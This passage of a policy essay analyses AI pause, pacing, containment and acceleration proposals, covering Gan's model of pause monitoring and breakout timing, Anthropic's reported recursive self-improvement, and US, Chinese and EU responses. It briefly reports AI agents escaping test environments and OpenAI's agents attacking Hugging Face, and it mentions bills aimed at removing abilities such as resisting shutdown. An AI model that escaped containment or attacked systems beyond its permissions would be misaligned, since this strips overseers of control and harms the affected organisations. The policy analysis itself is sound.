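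Naam's figures are consistent with a real acceleration, because AI can make researchers faster without finishing whole tasks alone. Staff told METR that Anthropic's research mostly advances this way. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR could not publish most of its best evidence, so outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement about the cause. The public evidence supports a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, but not yet a runaway process.

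### Why a pause may run out of time

Halting AI development does not remove the time pressure if chip factories keep working. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader, much like the "drafting" that ChinaTalk describes. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up in

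T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes about 13% of whatever remains. The follower starts by closing nearly 17 points a month and would catch up in six months if that rate held. But it slows to ten points a month by the time half the gap remains, so catching up takes about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, also gives 12 months.

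Now suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The time it has to do so is its response window, which is initially 12 months if the leader can restart at once.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. Their models and the gap between them stay the same, but compute doubles every six months in Gan's example. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so potential research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts later can therefore use more chips to cover the same distance in less time.

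| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

A shorter window requires inspectors to find cheating faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1 and an unanswered breakout at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, both countries race and the cheater loses 1.5 compared with the pause. Otherwise it gains 0.7. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

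In the example, neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. With that budget, inspectors need at least 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of detecting cheating. Gan calls this minimum the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9. Better monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than 1.5, so both countries would rather race.

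| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

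After month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, too little time would remain for a cheat to catch up. That is not because monitoring fails then.

These results are more precise than the assumptions behind them. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. With a 32% chance of detection, 68% of breakouts would succeed, so a government that wanted near-certainty would need far more monitoring.

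The model also assumes that losing the lead temporarily is decisive. In the same example, a leader that didn't notice the follower's breakout and waited out the full 36 months would fall behind, but would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by breaking out.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in the model's basic example. If Gan's calculation continues with the same inputs, the catch-up time falls to about two months after four years. Cooperation would last all five years only if monitoring cost about a sixth as much as in the example and the leader restarted immediately.

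Plan A's audited clusters and open research might make monitoring cheaper. But its pause would begin when AI is already at expert level, and such AI could help a secret project advance faster than Gan's example allows. Halting chip production would address the problem directly, because in the model the window shrinks only as compute grows. This favours the hardwired pause, although better algorithms could also shorten the window.

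### How speed affects each position

**Pause.** An agreement to pause can hold for only so many months, and starting early uses up some of them while models are still fairly weak. Gan also finds that an agreement can start too early to be enforceable. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. When Gan puts the danger of a race at 80%, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

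Starting late is also dangerous, because AI would keep improving while the tools to verify a pause were being developed. If that takes one to two years and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, task lengths would grow to between eight and 64 times their current level before the tools were ready. That supports the AI employees' request to start building the tools now. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, also thinks now is the time to prepare for recursive self-improvement, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

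The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens afterwards. In Gan's model, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 7% if the first country to finish can also end the danger from its rival's project. If the rival's project carries on, the chance is 79% even with the pause.

**Pacing.** Slowing down late can do more harm than good if a rival keeps racing. Gan tests a rule, similar to Amodei's speed limit, that makes researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. It takes effect mainly near the end, when AI is most capable, and gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems but less safety knowledge.

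A leader that spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout does much better, with a global risk of 41%. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that a leader acting alone should slow down early and use the time for safety research.

**Containment.** As followers speed up, the same capability gap gives the leader less time for testing and defence. If Chinese developers need seven months to close a gap, they would need three and a half at twice the speed. The gap could still become more valuable if each advance brings more military power.

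Chip controls also take time to work. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. When time is short, a leader may gain more by protecting its methods and models than by slowing the growth of its rival's chip supply.

**Preventive action.** A government that waits for clear evidence of a rival's breakthrough may have very little time to act. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing scientists in every field, but half of that progress comes in the last three months. The government would have to notice the breakthrough, issue a warning, try limited sabotage and wait for a response within that time. Governments would therefore be tempted to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

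**Accommodation.** Faster AI progress helps attackers most when defenders depend on slow institutions. In the earlier patching example, attackers got a new model after 90 days, when half of the vulnerable systems were still unpatched. If they got it after 45 days, 88% would be unpatched. AI could also help defenders find the flaws and write patches in seven days rather than 35, but 62% of systems would still be unpatched at day 45. The remaining delay is in installation, which better models do little to shorten unless organisations let them install the patches.

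**Acceleration.** The case for pushing harder weakens as the default pace rises. Doubling the speed brings a medical breakthrough forward by four years if it is eight years away, but by only one year if it is two years away. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also points out that each generation of models would leave less time to check the next. People mainly concerned with beating China can draw the opposite conclusion, because a short delay matters more when the race is nearly over.

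If Naam is right that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest, most of these deadlines would come later. Legislators would have time to learn from accidents, and defenders would have time to install patches.

### Who changed their minds, and why?

Amodei's position shifted between June and September 2026. In June he wanted government testing of frontier models, modeled on aircraft safety. He thought stricter rules might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but did not ask companies to slow down. By September he was asking them to slow down, though he wrote in an essay that month that he still thought a pause had made "little sense" in 2023.

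The change is partly a response to evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR later confirmed much of what Amodei had written about acceleration. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the company began arranging METR's investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep speeding up.

Researchers outside Anthropic also revised their views. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra, who works for METR, considers its findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations but no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. These views don't commit either researcher to a particular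 policy, but they make it less likely that Anthropic invented the acceleration for commercial reasons.

Self-interest better explains the form of Amodei's proposals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as saying that, apart from embedded evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also describes recursive self-improvement as its core business plan, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. Shortly before its stock market debut, Anthropic then released two stronger models, which Hindustan Times expected to help it fend off competitors (*Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). But the six-week training delay and 14-day wait that Anthropic announced at the end of November went further than Mowshowitz's reading would suggest.

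Dan Hendrycks changed his position for a different reason. In 2025 he regarded a moratorium as an aspiration rather than a workable plan, and proposed deterrence through MAIM instead. In November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. His reasons were mainly political, according to Constantin. He said he had favoured narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He also said the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians could now discuss a pause openly.

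The panel's moderator said Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before he spoke. Leaving those roles may have freed him to say what he already believed, or he may have left because his views had changed. Either way, his argument answers only part of his earlier objection, because American voters, who can make a pause more feasible in Washington, have no way to make China join one.

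## What have governments and voters chosen so far?

By early December 2026, none of the three largest AI regulators (the United States, China and the European Union) had ordered companies to stop or slow the training of frontier models. The American government had mostly chosen acceleration at home and containment abroad. Its opponents in Congress wanted a ban on superintelligence but lacked the votes to pass one.

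| Measure | Force | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| US data centre moratorium bill, March | Proposed | Pause, indirectly |
| US order on sharing models with the government before release, June | Voluntary | Acceleration, with some testing |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August | Binding | Pacing, but without a speed limit |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Proposed | Ban on superintelligence, pause for other advanced AI |
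| White House Accord, September | Voluntary | Acceleration, with self-regulation |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Announced | Accommodation |
| US rule on chips in foreign data centres, November | Binding | Containment |

### Trump's refusal to slow down

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Amodei had called for a slower pace ten days earlier. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so he was not necessarily endorsing the machines that Yudkowsky fears. A week after the speech, he signed an executive order making "super intelligence" the government's official term, as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

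Republican leaders in Congress took a similar position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. But ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders that month to speed up AI oversight bills because agents had escaped from test environments.

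The administration also promoted its approach abroad. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting on 1 and 2 September that two American officials co-hosted. The principles advise governments to apply each industry's existing rules to AI rather than create new regulators for it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

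1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

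Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

That summary is fair, because none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, sets a capability level at which it must stop, or lets an official block a model. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board, which could decide to carry on. Like the first step of Amodei's plan, the Accord brings in outsiders to check safety work, and it extends that promise to Meta and xAI. Microsoft, which is trying to build its own superintelligence, sent its chief executive to the meeting but did not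 sign.

According to the text, it may also make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". A law would make the checks compulsory, but it could not slow anyone down unless it set consequences for failing them.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

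The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks of announcing the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that this included models already on sale. The later version, which Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. It also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

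The new wording is narrower, but it leaves unclear whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or of the best experts. The average-adult standard would forbid much weaker models. Nobody can safely test whether an AI is able to disempower humanity, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence. These uncertainties matter to developers because an individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

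A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. It would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt work on AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. That would be much stricter than Amodei's speed limit, which only delays the use of each new model in that research.

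The pause would end once the department was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This exit condition is easy to verify, but meeting it would be little evidence that development had become safe. An administration could end the pause early by quickly writing weak rules, or prolong it by taking years to finish the rules.

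The American pause would start without waiting for China, although the bill makes international agreements, allied coordination and export controls part of the policy. If setting up the department and writing its rules took 18 months, that would be more than twice the estimated American lead. The sponsors would probably need an agreement with China, or a department that was ready sooner, to keep the lead during the pause.

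Some employees of the leading laboratories support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress that received it. If it does not pass before the Congress elected in November takes over in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could then veto it, so a compulsory American pause before he leaves office in January 2029 would need either his support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

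### What China's advisers want

Chinese experts quoted in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who refused. According to Qi, they believed both camps hoped to contain China and keep American dominance. They wanted more open and inclusive international governance instead.

Senior advisers gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, the *South China Morning Post* reported the next day. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He thought regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

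Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. This is close to what Amodei wants from an American law, though Gong rejects the slowdown that goes with it.

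Gao's narrower rule could be hard to apply. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that even the top developers might be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits, Free Press Journal reports. If so, a regulator trying to stop systems from rewriting their goals would have to act before the danger was certain, and might also hold back harmless models.

These men advise the government but don't decide its policy. China has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. President Xi Jinping has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November he told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites China's state news agency. None of this commits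 China to a slower pace, but it suggests that talks could begin with incident reporting and self-modifying systems, on which Chinese advisers and American supporters of pacing already partly agree.

### Has the US–China dialogue begun?

Beijing confirmed in May that it would hold formal talks with Washington on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. After Trump and Xi met again in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

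On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

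By early December there was no clear public evidence that either had started work. Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that their status was unclear and that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the November summit in Shenzhen.

A working channel could help even if neither country slowed down. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese company's systems, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a US government attack, and an early warning could prevent retaliation. But the United States would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control, and the details might reveal what the company's models could do. Gong says the two sides must first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they have to report.

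Trump and Xi did reach one agreement in Shenzhen, that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment in 2024, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are forms of accommodation, since they are meant to make a rival's AI less frightening without limiting its development. They are very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved what a machine proposed.

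Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but does not report what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. This announcement is too little to count as a change of policy. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

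### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal power over frontier models. Its Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

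These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The European law is closest to pacing, because an official can keep a model off the market until its developer deals with the danger. But it doesn't limit how fast AI may advance, and a company that meets its duties may train models of any size. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit new training runs even a tenth the size at which the European duties start.

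The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has much less influence over a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own research. Recursive self-improvement would happen in that kind of internal research. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade a company to improve its safety work everywhere, since training a separate model for Europe would be expensive.

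### What Americans told pollsters

Polls suggest that most Americans prefer caution to speed, though the answers depend on the options offered. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. They chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Because that option mentioned data security as well as safety, some people may have chosen it to protect their privacy.

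The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked more directly about superhuman AI in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. A combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop such AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Amodei, who opposes a pause, could probably accept a demand for proof of safety if he could decide what counted as proof.

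Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show how the events of 2026 changed opinion. Neither included a question on whether the United States should stop if China continued, which is the choice politicians think they face.

### What the data centre votes show

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres, KJZZ reports. The issue has brought together Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

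Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of what voters think about frontier AI. Many residents object to noise and pollution, and would do so even if the data centre ran only existing models. Some might be content if the company built it in another state. A person who fears superintelligence might welcome a local data centre that served hospitals. Trump's advice to communities was "Make them pay", which could satisfy people who dislike the local effects but would not address fears of extinction.

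The votes could still affect frontier development by making it harder to build computing capacity. Companies might respond by building abroad, but Trump says he will penalise those that do. If he does, local resistance would limit American companies more than it does now, and his penalties would add to the pressure for a slowdown, which he opposes.

Sanders has tried to turn this resistance into a wider restriction on AI. In March he introduced a separate Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which went to the Senate's commerce committee. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would slow the growth of American compute, but companies could keep improving their models on the chips they already have, and construction in China would continue.
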